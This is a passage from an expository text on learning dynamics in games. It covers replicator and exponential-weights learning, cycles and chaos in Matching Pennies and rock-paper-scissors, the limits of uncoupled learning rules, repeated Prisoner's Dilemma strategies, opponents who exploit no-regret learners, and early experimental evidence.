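K is largest, at 1/16, when both players show heads half the time, and it is zero when either player always makes the same move. Each value in between corresponds to a closed loop around the centre. Since the centre is the only rest point inside the square, the players circle their loop forever. If the matching player starts at 0.6 and the opponent at 0.3, K is 0.0504, and each player's probability of heads swings between 0.28 and 0.72. A small loop takes about 2π, or 6.3, units of time, and larger loops take longer. For two Cross learners with payoffs of 1 and 0 and a step size of 0.01, one lap would last about 1,260 rounds if chance did not push them off the loop.

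Other games of pure conflict have a similar constant. If (x*, y*) is an equilibrium in which both players use all their moves, and both learn at the same speed, then Σᵢ x*ᵢ ln xᵢ + Σⱼ y*ⱼ ln yⱼ never changes, where i runs over the first player's moves and j over the second's. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this makes the product of all six probabilities constant.

Legacci and colleagues find the same kind of behaviour in harmonic games, in which, at each outcome, the gains from every switch either player could make alone add up to zero. In these games almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Any finite game is the sum of a potential game, where play settles, and a harmonic game, where play circles, so most games fall somewhere between these two types.

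In a game between learners, a fully mixed equilibrium cannot attract nearby play. The reason lies in the Jacobian, a table of how each probability's rate of change responds to a small change in each probability. If nearby paths approach the equilibrium at an exponential rate, the entries on the table's diagonal must add up to a negative number. But at a fully mixed equilibrium all of a player's moves have the same payoff, so a small change in her own mixture leaves its rate of change at zero, and the diagonal adds up to zero. In a single population of animals, more hawks lower the payoff to playing hawk, which is why the half-and-half mixture in Hawk-Dove attracts a population but not a pair of learners.

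### Averages over time

Players on a loop never settle at half and half, but each player's mix averages half and half over a full lap. The quantity ln(x/(1 − x)) changes at the rate 2(2y − 1). Since x returns to its starting value after a lap, these changes cancel, so y averages exactly one half. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that x also averages one half. Each player's average payoff over a lap is 0, as in equilibrium.

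Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat, in *Time average replicator and best reply dynamics*, derive this from a link with best replies. Under exponential weights with Γ = 1, a move's score at time t is t times the average payoff that the move has earned or would have earned so far. In a two-player game, that average is the move's expected payoff against Y, the average of the opponent's mixed strategies up to time t. A player who starts with equal probabilities therefore has

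xᵢ = e^(t(AY)ᵢ) / [ e^(t(AY)₁) + … + e^(t(AY)ₙ) ].

This is the exponential rule applied to the opponent's average past play, with a choice intensity of t, which grows without limit. If the opponent has averaged 52 percent heads over 10 units of time, the matching player shows heads with probability 0.69. If he has averaged 52 percent over 100 units, she shows heads with probability 0.9997. (On a loop the opponent's average approaches one half so quickly that her probability never goes to such extremes.)

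A replicator learner thus gets increasingly close to playing a best reply to the opponent's average past play. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, the player always chooses an exact best reply to that average. The learner's own average strategy X moves towards her current strategy x at the rate (x − X)/t, so X follows fictitious play with an error that shrinks over time. Continuous-time fictitious play is the same as the best reply dynamics, in which players switch directly to the best available move, except that time is rescaled.

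Results about best replies therefore carry over to replicator averages. In two-player zero-sum games, the averages converge to the set of Nash equilibria, even though play itself may cycle. In any two-player game, if the averages converge, they converge to an equilibrium. This result can fail with three players, because a move's payoff then depends on the product of two opponents' probabilities, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages.

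The averages need not converge either. When one population plays rock-paper-scissors with a win earning 1 and a loss costing 2, the path spirals outwards and passes close to all rock, all paper and all scissors in turn. It stays near each about twice as long as the one before. At the end of a stay, the latest move accounts for about 4/7 of all play so far, the one before it for 2/7 and the third for 1/7. The average keeps moving around a triangle, known as the Shapley triangle after Lloyd Shapley, who found in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle for ever.

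The approximation is good only late in the game, and by then early play may already have determined which equilibrium the players approach. Castro gives conditions under which replicator and best-reply learners reach the same pure equilibrium from a sizeable set of starting points. She also reports games by Golman and Page in which the two rules lead to one particular equilibrium from almost entirely different starting points.

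Viossat constructs a seven-move game in which learning leads away from the only Nash equilibrium, which mixes moves 1, 2 and 3 equally. Moves 1 to 3 form an outward-spiralling rock-paper-scissors game, and so do moves 5 to 7. As the first cycle widens, the population spends long stretches near move 3, against which move 4 does best. Move 4 spreads and then gives way to moves 5 to 7, which go on cycling among themselves. From almost every starting point, all three moves used in the equilibrium die out. This result is for one population, so it applies directly to two learners only if they start with identical strategies.

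### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Two learners in Matching Pennies cannot behave chaotically, because two numbers describe their state and the constant K confines them to a curve. Rock-paper-scissors takes four numbers, two for each player, so one constant restricts the motion much less. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) applies the replicator equation to two players of this game, each with her own mixed strategy. A win earns 1 and a loss −1, as usual, but a tie earns ε for the first player and −ε for the second. The paper's example is two television companies that compete for the same slot, with an audience that prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show sport, the company with the better sports coverage gains a small advantage.

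The only equilibrium is still to choose each move a third of the time. With ε = 0, every computed path was regular, a combination of steady rhythms. With ε = 0.25 or 0.5, some starting points led to regular motion and others to chaos, in which nearby paths separate exponentially. In one set of runs, both players began with rock at 0.5. The second player began with paper and scissors at 0.25 each, and the first began with paper at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 or 0.05. With ε = 0.5, the runs with paper at 0.01 to 0.04 were chaotic and the run with paper at 0.05 was regular. In the most chaotic run, small differences grew by a factor of e about every 16 units of time. At that rate, an error of 0.001 in a probability reaches 0.1 after roughly 75 units.

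Because the game is still zero-sum, a quantity that stays constant during learning keeps the players away from both the equilibrium and the pure strategies. Sato and colleagues note that players earn the equilibrium payoff on average along every path, but their payoffs vary more than at equilibrium, so a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium.

If the two tie payoffs do not sum to zero, the constant disappears. With tie payoffs of −0.1 and 0.05, the players drift outwards and cycle from rock to paper to scissors, spending steadily longer near each move. With 0.1 and −0.05, the time spent near each move also grows on average, but irregularly.

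### What forgetting changes

When old scores fade at the rate α, the overall spread of nearby paths shrinks over time. In Matching Pennies the loops become spirals that close in on the point where both players choose heads half the time. Near that point, each lap is e^(−2πλ) times as wide as the one before, where λ = α/Γ. With λ = 0.1, that is a little over half.

Play does not always settle down when players forget. Sato and Crutchfield gave both players in rock-paper-scissors a forgetting rate of 0.01 and set the first player's tie payoff to 0.5. Play was drawn to a repeating cycle when the second player's tie payoff was 0.025, and to a chaotic pattern when it was −0.365. When the game was close to pure conflict, the players could reach the equilibrium. For players with perfect memories, the starting point permanently determines whether play is regular or chaotic, whereas forgetful players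 who start in quite different places can end up in the same chaotic pattern.

### When the steps are not tiny

The learning rules agree only to first order in the step size. They differ by terms proportional to its square, and over many rounds these terms can determine the outcome.

Suppose that two players in Matching Pennies update by exponential weights after every round and know each other's current probabilities, so luck plays no part. Let u and v be the logarithms of their odds of heads. Near the centre, one round changes u to u + Γv and v to v − Γu. This multiplies the distance from the centre by √(1 + Γ²), so the loop becomes an outward spiral. Legacci and colleagues report that exponential weights diverge in this way in two-player zero-sum games with fully mixed equilibria. If scores also fade, the factor becomes √((1 − α)² + Γ²), so a little forgetting reverses the spiral.

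| Choice intensity Γ | Rounds per lap | Growth of the loop per lap, no forgetting | Forgetting rate that stops the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 628 | 3% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 63 | 37% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 350% | 13% |

The loop therefore closes only with infinitely small steps and perfect memory. A small change to either turns it into a spiral.

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compare three models that all have the replicator equation as their limit. In the first, animals reproduce in separate generations, as in Taylor and Jonker's version. In the second, people imitate others in proportion to payoff differences. The third is exponential weights. The paper studies a very simple case, a single population playing a game with two moves, where each move does better the rarer it is. Under the replicator equation, the population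 always converges to the game's mixed equilibrium.

Hawk-Dove with the earlier payoffs belongs to this class once we subtract a constant from each column so that the worse move earns 0. The table shows a population that starts with 60 percent hawks and takes steps of size 5.

| Model | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | settles at 0.50 |
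| Imitation | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.29 | alternates between 0.28 and 0.72 |
| Exponential weights | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.24 | alternates between 0.14 and 0.86 |

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove that the reproduction model converges for every step size. Dividing by the population's total growth keeps it from overshooting, and in the limit of infinitely large steps it reaches the equilibrium in one generation. The imitation model always converges if one move's equilibrium share is below a third. If both shares are above a third, large steps make the equilibrium unstable, and if both are between about 44 and 56 percent, still larger steps produce chaos. Under exponential weights, steps above a threshold make every such equilibrium unstable. Large enough steps then lead to chaos, unless the two equilibrium shares are equal, in which case play alternates as in the table.

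The dynamics are chaotic in the sense defined by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, meaning that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths come arbitrarily close together and then move apart again, infinitely often. An earlier paper proved the same for two individual learners in a congestion game.

These steps are large. In Hawk-Dove the threshold under exponential weights is Γ = 4, at which a payoff advantage of 1 in a single round multiplies the odds of a move by 55. Few people would react so strongly to one round. But steps also grow with the time between updates if the player adds up payoffs instead of averaging them. Someone with Γ = 0.5 who plays the same mixture for 10 rounds and then responds to the totals takes steps of size 5, which is above the threshold. Chaos requires much larger steps. When one move's equilibrium share is 45 percent, the equilibrium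 first becomes unstable under exponential weights at a step of about 8 (with payoffs scaled so that the two gains from being the rare type sum to 1), but a cycle of period three, a standard sign of chaos, appears only at about 55.

### Why no simple rule reaches every equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no smooth learning rule of a very broad kind always finds the equilibrium. These rules are uncoupled and depend on the past only through everybody's current mixed strategies. The result holds whether or not players try to improve or do anything else sensible.

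The proof uses a game that James Jordan introduced. Three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 for differing from player 2, player 2 for differing from player 3, and player 3 for differing from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays heads half the time. If player 3 instead earns slightly more for differing with one choice than with the other, player 1 must play heads with a probability p close to, but not equal to, one half to keep player 3 indifferent. The other two players still play heads half the time.

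A rule that always reaches equilibrium must stand still at this new point in the new game. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, and the rule cannot use player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stand still at the same point in the old game. Varying player 3's payoffs can put p anywhere near one half, so player 1's rate of change does not respond to player 1's own probability. The same holds for players 2 and 3. The diagonal of the Jacobian is therefore zero, as it was for the replicator equation, so the equilibrium cannot attract nearby play at an exponential rate.

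The theorem does not rule out success in special families of games, and uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium in games of pure conflict, potential games and games that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating dominated moves. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that knowing a game belongs to such a family already reveals something about the other player's payoffs. In a game of pure conflict, for instance, the other player's payoffs are one's own with the sign reversed. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, in which players may base their moves on a shared signal such as a traffic light. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest a "Coordination Conservation Law", not meant too literally, under which some coordination must be present either in the equilibrium concept or in the rule.

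They also distinguish being in equilibrium from reaching it. A player needs only her own payoffs and the others' strategies to see that she has no reason to deviate. An uncoupled rule may use exactly that information, but that information is not enough to find an equilibrium.

Random search avoids the obstacle. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds are certain to reach a pure equilibrium eventually if one exists. Under one such rule, a player repeats a move if the last two rounds were identical and the move was a best reply, and otherwise chooses at random. Unlike gradual learners, these players try outcomes blindly until they reach one that nobody wants to leave, which could take very long in a large game.

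### Learners with extra internal state

Hart and Mas-Colell's rules store only the current mixed strategies. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, keep the rule uncoupled but let each player store additional numbers. Each player follows the replicator equation with a corrected payoff for each move. The correction depends on the difference between current payoffs and a running average of past ones, so it vanishes when payoffs stop changing, and an equilibrium remains a rest point.

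Anticipation can damp the cycles in Matching Pennies. Suppose that both players respond to each move's payoff plus k times the rate at which that payoff is currently changing. Each player then starts to adjust before the opponent's shift is complete, so near the centre the loop becomes an inward spiral that shrinks at the rate k/(1 + k²). With k = 0.1, the spiral shrinks about as fast as with a forgetting rate of 0.1 and Γ = 1. Unlike forgetting, which pulls players towards equal probabilities wherever the equilibrium lies, anticipation does not move the equilibrium.

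Toonsi and Shamma prove that for any finite game with an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium that meets a mild regularity condition, some correction of this general type makes nearby play converge to the equilibrium exponentially fast. The correction still works if the payoffs change slightly. They extend the result to players who see only the payoff of the move they made.

The theorem covers only play that starts near the equilibrium. No single correction works in every game, because for some pairs of games no rule can learn the mixed equilibria of both. Some mixed equilibria are learnable only if the player's extra numbers would be unstable on their own, and such a learner may fail at the easier problem of finding the best move in an environment that never changes. The proof also chooses the corrections for all players together, using everyone's payoffs. Each player's rule is uncoupled once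 it is running, but the theorem does not explain how players who don't know each other's payoffs could come to use the right rules.

### Computing the cycles

Play that does not converge to an equilibrium may still converge to a cycle. To find such cycles, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, start from a graph with a node for each combination of pure moves and an arrow wherever one player gains by switching. In Matching Pennies, the four combinations form a ring. In Jordan's game, six of the eight combinations form a ring, and arrows lead into it from the other two.

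Under best-reply dynamics, players stay at one combination of moves while the moves' scores change at constant rates, until another move overtakes a current one. The scores at each switch are a linear function of the scores at the previous switch, so multiplying the matrices of these functions around a cycle gives one matrix for a whole lap. If the cycle is stable, this matrix has a single largest eigenvalue, greater than one, and each lap takes longer than the last by that factor. Checking the eigenvalue and whether the players switch in the right order gives a fast test of whether a given cycle is stable, though finding a stable cycle may still be hard. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable under best-reply dynamics exactly when it is stable under the replicator equation, and that any cycle without arrows leading out of it attracts nearby replicator play.

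Matching Pennies is a borderline case. Its largest eigenvalues have size one, successive laps do not get longer, and the time average converges to the equilibrium. In Jordan's game, play is drawn to the cycle. At each of the cycle's six outcomes, two of the three players earn 1 and the third earns 0. The players therefore earn 2 in total by failing to learn the equilibrium, where they would earn 1.5.

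### A failure of learning or of equilibrium?

Sato and colleagues argue that a learning rule that produces regular cycles is probably too simple to describe a person, because anyone with even a crude ability to extrapolate could exploit the pattern. For example, when the matching player on the loop described above shows heads 72 percent of the time, an opponent who notices and plays tails wins 0.44 per round on average. Chaotic play gives even an intelligent opponent little to extrapolate, so the learner faces no similar pressure to change. Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at equilibrium or in chaos.

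The conjecture fits Matching Pennies well, where anticipation does lead to equilibrium. It is less convincing as a general claim, since Toonsi and Shamma's results suggest that the kind of sophistication players need differs from game to game. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem also shows that any smooth rule that stores only current strategies and ignores the other players' payoffs must fail to reach equilibrium in some games, so the problem is not specific to the replicator equation. We therefore can't assume that players will learn a mixed equilibrium just because it is the only one.

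Biggar and Papadimitriou follow an earlier proposal by Papadimitriou and Piliouras to treat the stable outcomes of learning, whether equilibria or cycles, as the meaning of a game. Their equivalence theorem makes this more attractive, because two quite different dynamics lead to the same outcomes. But the outcomes still depend on the step size, as the hawk populations above show, and so on the learners as well as the game.

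Equilibrium therefore remains a good prediction for games with dominant moves, for play that begins near a strict equilibrium, and for long-run averages in games of pure conflict. In other games, predicting a mixed equilibrium requires evidence about how people learn. The population-of-ideas reading describes how probabilities change from round to round and does not imply that they settle, so endless cycling alone cannot refute it. In Matching Pennies, both the reading and the equilibrium predict that each side will show heads half the time on average, so we can distinguish them only by examining each pair's play over time, as experimenters looking for cycles have done.

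## When the ideas are whole strategies for the repeated game

Learners who follow the replicator equation end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defection is dominant in the stage game. But the game is repeated, and players who care about later rounds can do better by making their cooperation depend on what the other player does. A learner whose ideas are single moves cannot try this, because her mind holds only a share for cooperating and a share for defecting, and none for "cooperate if the other player just did."

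### Why learning over single moves ends in defection

Suppose her opponent plays Tit for Tat, cooperating in the first round and then repeating her previous move. With the payoffs used earlier, she would earn 3 per round by always cooperating. But under exponential weights, defection's score rises by more than cooperation's in every round, whatever he does. With Γ = 0.5 and equal starting weights, her probability of cooperating is below one in 20,000 after 20 rounds. He then defects as well, and each earns 1 per round.

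Her regret stays small even though she has turned a willing cooperator into a defector. De Farias and Megiddo use this case in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* to argue that low regret is the wrong goal when the opponent reacts.

A Cross learner, who uses only the payoffs she receives, does no better if her steps are small. The punishment for a defection arrives one round later, and she attributes it to the move she makes in that round.

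Whether a player gains by defecting in the repeated game depends on how much the player values future rounds. The discount factor δ is the weight of each round's payoff relative to the one before. A factor of 0.9 can also mean that every round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. Against Tit for Tat, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, which is a net gain only if δ is below 2/3. Defecting forever is a net gain only if δ is below 1/2. So neither player has a reason to deviate when both play Tit for Tat with δ = 0.9.

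### Tit for Tat against always defecting

Each idea can be a complete plan for the match. Suppose each mind holds just two ideas, Tit for Tat and always defecting, and δ = 0.9. Two Tit for Tat players each earn 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Against a defector, Tit for Tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, while the defector earns 5 + 9 = 14. Two defectors earn 10 each.

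| | Tit for Tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **Always defect** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Neither strategy is dominant in this table. If Tit for Tat has the share y in the opponent's mind, it earns 9 + 21y in the learner's own, and always defecting earns 10 + 4y. With x as the share of Tit for Tat in the learner's mind, the two-sided replicator equation becomes

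dx/dt = x(1 − x)(17y − 1) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(17x − 1).

Tit for Tat therefore grows in one mind exactly when its share in the other exceeds 1/17, or about 6 percent. Compared with always defecting, it loses 1 point against a defector and gains 16 against another Tit for Tat player. For other discount factors the threshold is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), which is one half at δ = 0.6 and 1/197 at δ = 0.99.

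Both players can end up cooperating even if one starts with a Tit for Tat share below 1/17. Suppose the first player starts with Tit for Tat at 20 percent and the second at 1 percent. The first player's share falls at first, because the second almost always defects, but the second player's share rises and passes 1/17 before the first player's falls below it. If both learn at the same speed, x(1 − x)¹⁶ divided by y(1 − y)¹⁶ stays constant, which gives the exact boundary between cooperation and mutual defection. If the first player starts at 20 percent, the second needs to start above only about 0.6 percent for both to end up cooperating. About 1 percent of all pairs of starting shares lead to mutual defection.

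This success depends partly on which ideas the minds hold. If they also hold "always cooperate", that idea earns 30 against Tit for Tat, the same as Tit for Tat earns against itself. The two ideas earn the same whenever both players cooperate, but a defector earns 50 against an unconditional cooperator. When defection has nearly died out, it can return if "always cooperate" makes up more than 4/9 of the other mind.

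Galla studied two learners who chose among these three ideas in matches of ten rounds, and subtracted a small amount from Tit for Tat's payoff for its complexity. Against Tit for Tat, unconditional cooperation then earns 3 per round and Tit for Tat earns 2.92, and always defecting is the only strict equilibrium. Learners who forgot nothing ended up always defecting. Moderate forgetting could keep them near a mixture of the two cooperative strategies.

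### What it costs to learn over strategies

One round is enough to score a move in the stage game, but a strategy that responds to the other player has to be scored over several. Against an opponent playing Tit for Tat, a defector has earned more than a Tit for Tat player after one round (5 to 3), the same after two, and less from the third round on. A learner who applies Cross's rule to whole matches therefore has to finish each match before updating, which takes ten rounds on average instead of one.

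Scoring the strategies she didn't play is harder still. With single moves, she could look up what her other move would have earned against her opponent's move. With whole strategies, she would have to know his strategy, and his moves may not reveal it. If she has played Tit for Tat and he has cooperated throughout, he may be playing Tit for Tat himself or cooperating unconditionally. Always defecting would have earned her 14 in the first case and 50 in the second. Galla's learners avoid this problem because each observes which strategy the other used.

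De Farias and Megiddo's remedy uses only payoffs the learner has received. Their learner picks a strategy, follows it for several rounds and records the average payoff. Each time she returns to a strategy, she follows it for longer than before. She usually picks the strategy with the best average, but she sometimes tests one at random, less often as time goes on. This is not replicator learning, because she doesn't pick strategies in proportion to their shares. But it lets her discover that an opponent is willing to cooperate, and in the long run her average payoff is at least as high as the average any strategy earned while she followed it.

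That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because how well a strategy does depends on the moves played before she adopts it. Suppose she tests always defecting against a Tit for Tat player and then switches to Tit for Tat herself. She copies his latest move, which was a defection, and both go on defecting forever. If she had switched to always cooperating instead, she would have earned 3 per round after a single bad round. An opponent who never forgives a defection will punish her forever for testing it once, whatever strategy she adopts next.

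De Farias and Megiddo, in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, therefore define the value of a strategy as the average payoff it can secure from any point in the game, after any history of play. Their learner can approach the best such value, but the time this takes depends on how often she tests strategies. If she tests a randomly chosen strategy in phase i with probability 1/i, their bound on the time grows exponentially with the number of strategies. If the testing probability declines more slowly, the bound grows only as a power of that number. Testing every strategy at the start takes fewer phases than either schedule, but then she cannot notice if her opponent changes.

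Even short games have an enormous number of strategies. A strategy for n rounds must specify a move after every possible sequence of the other player's moves, which allows 2^(2ⁿ − 1) strategies. That is 128 for three rounds, about 2 billion for five, and more than 10³⁰⁷ for ten. Replicator dynamics never introduce a strategy that is missing at the start, so whoever sets up the model largely decides the outcome by choosing which strategies to include, as happened above when "always cooperate" was added.

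### Sequences with restarts

Fixed sequences of moves are one way to keep the list of strategies finite. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) applies the replicator equation to a large population of players who each carry a sequence of m moves and repeat the last one forever. Two players who meet follow their sequences until their moves differ. Both then start again from the beginning, so the threat of a restart replaces the threat of retaliation.

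This threat works only if the beginning is unpleasant. Suppose both players follow "defect, cooperate, cooperate and so on", with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and almost no discounting. A player who defects in the second round earns 5 and is sent back to the start. Repeating this earns 1 and 5 in turn, an average of 3 per round. That is as good as cooperating, so the sequence is not stable. If the sequence opens with two defections, the deviator earns 1, 1, 5 over and over, an average of 2.33. Russell and colleagues call these opening defections a hazing period. They prove that with these payoffs a cooperative sequence is stable exactly when it opens with at least two defections and ends in cooperation.

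The rest of the sequence is arbitrary, so for m of three or more there are 1 + 2^(m−3) stable sequences, including permanent defection, or 17 for m = 7. With m = 3 and almost no discounting, a third of all starting mixtures lead the population to permanent defection and the rest lead it to "defect, defect, cooperate". For longer sequences, Russell and colleagues show that the share leading to permanent defection is at most 1/(2m − 3), or one in eleven for m = 7, so it approaches zero as m grows.

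The population rarely finds the best sequence, however. In simulations from 100,000 starting points, sequences with more hazing than necessary attracted the largest shares, and the most rewarding sequence attracted fewer starting points as m increased. A sequence that cooperates early does badly while many others are still defecting. With these payoffs, no cooperative sequence is stable if pairs whose moves agree still restart by accident with probability one half or more.

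These players change their minds only by copying someone else, and the shares describe the population. Strict equilibria also attract two learners who hold the sequences as ideas, so that part of the result carries over. The proportions of starting points that lead to each outcome may differ, because each learner's payoffs depend on the other's mixture rather than her own.

### Learning how to respond

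Another way to limit the list is to describe a strategy by a few adjustable numbers. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulate 2,500 learners who each have two such numbers, the probability p of cooperating after the other player has cooperated and the probability q of cooperating after a defection. Both stay between 0.001 and 0.999. Tit for Tat is roughly p = 1 and q = 0. In every step, each learner plays everyone and then moves p and q in the direction that would raise her average payoff fastest. Unlike Russell and colleagues' players, she is learning, but this is not a replicator equation because she holds one strategy and adjusts it.

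Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c = ½ and raises the other player's by b = 1. Cooperating more often raises a player's payoff only if the other player's p exceeds their q by more than c/b, because otherwise the extra cooperation she gets back is worth less than the payoff she gives up. With random starting strategies, the difference between p and q is too small on average, so everyone becomes less forgiving.

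The outcome depends on how fast people learn. When all learners had the same learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it approached generous Tit for Tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Fast learners abandon reciprocity early, but slow learners still have a high p when most of the others are defecting. Their p then hardly changes, because there is almost no cooperation to respond to. Once forgiveness has collapsed, these reciprocators make it profitable for others to reciprocate.

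Wolfe and Plotkin also disturbed populations that had reached generous Tit for Tat, in 500 simulations of each kind. Populations with varied learning rates always returned to full reciprocity, and those with equal rates never did. Small random changes in strategy could also rescue a population with equal rates, but two learners who played only each other ended up defecting even with such changes. This last finding is the most relevant to two players in a repeated game, and it suggests that two people who have to reach reciprocity by small adjustments may not get there. It doesn't contradict the Tit for Tat example, because each mind there already held a fully formed reciprocal strategy and only had to shift weight towards it.

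### An opponent who knows the rule

Another objection to replicator learning applies whether the ideas are moves or strategies. An opponent who knows how the learner adjusts can choose his moves to influence her.

In Hawk-Dove he only has to play hawk every time. Her share of hawk then shrinks towards zero, and he earns nearly 2 per round while she earns nothing. If she starts at one half with Γ = 1, he gives up about 2 points in total while she learns this. He obtains the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a mixed strategy and letting the other player reply as well as possible. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove that under mild conditions an opponent can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any learner whose average regret goes to zero.

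Against some learners the opponent can do even better. The following game is Deng and colleagues' example with one payoff fixed at 0.1. The opponent chooses the row and receives the first number, and the learner chooses the column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No commitment earns the opponent more than 0. He would like her to play Right against Bottom, but if he plays Bottom more than half the time, her best reply is Middle. Instead he plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. By round 500 Left has a score of 50, Right 0 and Middle −500, so she has been playing Left. Once he switches, Left loses a point per round and falls behind Right after 50 rounds, while Middle needs all 500 rounds to catch up. She spends the last 450 rounds playing Right, and he earns 2 in each of them, or 0.9 per round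 over the whole game. (This assumes that she nearly always makes the move with the highest score.)

She ends with no regret, since her total is about 0 and no single column would have earned more. But Middle would have earned her 1 in each of the 450 rounds when she played Right. Theorists call this shortfall swap regret, meaning what she would have gained by replacing one of her moves with another every time she played it. Deng and colleagues show that an opponent cannot beat the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round if the learner's average swap regret goes to zero, if she has only two moves, or if the game is one of pure conflict. Exponential weights does not guarantee low swap regret, so a learner who wants this protection needs a different rule.

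### How much the opponent can gain

In games of pure conflict the danger is small. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) works out the best play against a learner who follows the replicator equation exactly. The opponent's total gain above the equilibrium payoff is at most (ln n)/Γ, where n is the number of moves she can choose from. This is the same as the bound on her regret, since whatever she loses he wins. With three moves and Γ = 0.1, he gains at most 11 points however long they play. Her scores depend only on the totals, so one constant mixture does as well for him as any plan.

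The opponent can earn slightly more when the game is played in separate rounds instead of continuously. Suppose the learner is the matching player in Matching Pennies, uses exponential weights with step size Γ = 0.1, and starts evenly split. The opponent shows heads and earns 0 on average. She now shows heads with probability 0.55, so he shows tails and earns 0.10 on average. Her scores for heads and tails are then equal again, so he can repeat the cycle and average 0.05 per round. Assos and colleagues prove that with payoffs between −1 and 1, separate rounds add at most Γ/2 per round to his earnings, so a learner with a small step size loses little.

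In other games he can gain a fixed amount per round, as the game with three columns shows, but he may be unable to compute the best plan. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that no efficient method can always find a sequence of moves whose average payoff is within a certain fixed amount of the best possible. The result covers exponential weights and many similar rules. It assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproved belief that some problems with easily checked solutions can't be solved efficiently. The result may not protect a learner in a small game, because the proof uses games whose number of moves grows with the number of rounds. In a game with three columns, a good plan is easy to find by hand.

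The opponent also has to know the learner's payoffs and her rule. But always playing hawk requires very little knowledge, and other learning rules have the same problem. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, considers uncoupled rules that lead to a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one. He proves that if both players use such a rule, at least one would want to switch. A player would do better, averaged over all games, by teaching the other, and would earn at least the Stackelberg payoff. The result doesn't cover what happens when both players try to teach. In Hawk-Dove, two players who both keep playing hawk lose 1 per round.

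Being taught can also benefit the learner. In the Stag Hunt, an opponent who keeps hunting the stag leads her to join him, and both earn 5 instead of 3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with single moves, her probability of cooperating falls whatever her opponent does, so he can't teach her anything or earn much more than 1 per round from her. When her ideas are instead Tit for Tat and always defecting, and her opponent always plays Tit for Tat, its share x in her mind grows at the rate 16x(1 − x), and both end up earning 30 per match.

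Schipper finds that the conflict between learning and teaching disappears in games where one outcome is better for both players than every other. The game with these two ideas is one of them. Adding "always cooperate" changes this, because an opponent who always defects against that idea earns 50. He gains by defecting when "always cooperate" makes up more than 4/9 of her mind and Tit for Tat makes up the rest.

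## Whether people learn this way

Everything so far follows from assumptions about how players learn. To find out whether people learn this way, experimenters pay volunteers to play a small game many times and compare their moves with those a learning rule would produce.

### What the reading predicts

If a player's mind is a population of ideas, she should gradually shift towards moves that have earned higher payoffs. Because of the factor x(1 − x), a player who shows heads 95 percent of the time should change about a fifth as fast as one who shows heads half the time, for the same difference in payoffs.

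Her probabilities should also never jump. A Cross learner with a step size of 0.1 who starts out making a move with probability 0.1 needs at least 21 rounds to reach 0.9, even if she makes that move every round and always gets the highest payoff. Exponential weights can move faster, but only with steps so large that the replicator equation no longer describes the learning well. Finally, the mixtures should cycle in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

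These predictions are hard to test because experimenters see a player's moves but not the probabilities behind them. With payoffs of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the same Cross learner, when choosing between two moves with nearly equal probability, repeats a move with probability 0.55 after winning and 0.50 after losing. An experimenter comparing these two frequencies for one player would need about 1,600 rounds for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Experiments are usually much shorter, so most tests pool many players.

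### Playing with and without a view of the opponent

Mookherjee and Sopher (1994), in *Learning-Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game*, compared two groups of ten pairs who played Matching Pennies repeatedly. Only one group received information about the opponent's past choices and payoffs. In the group without this information, players' own experience with each choice affected what they did next, as it would under Cross's rule. The informed players' choices were much closer to independent draws with fixed probabilities.

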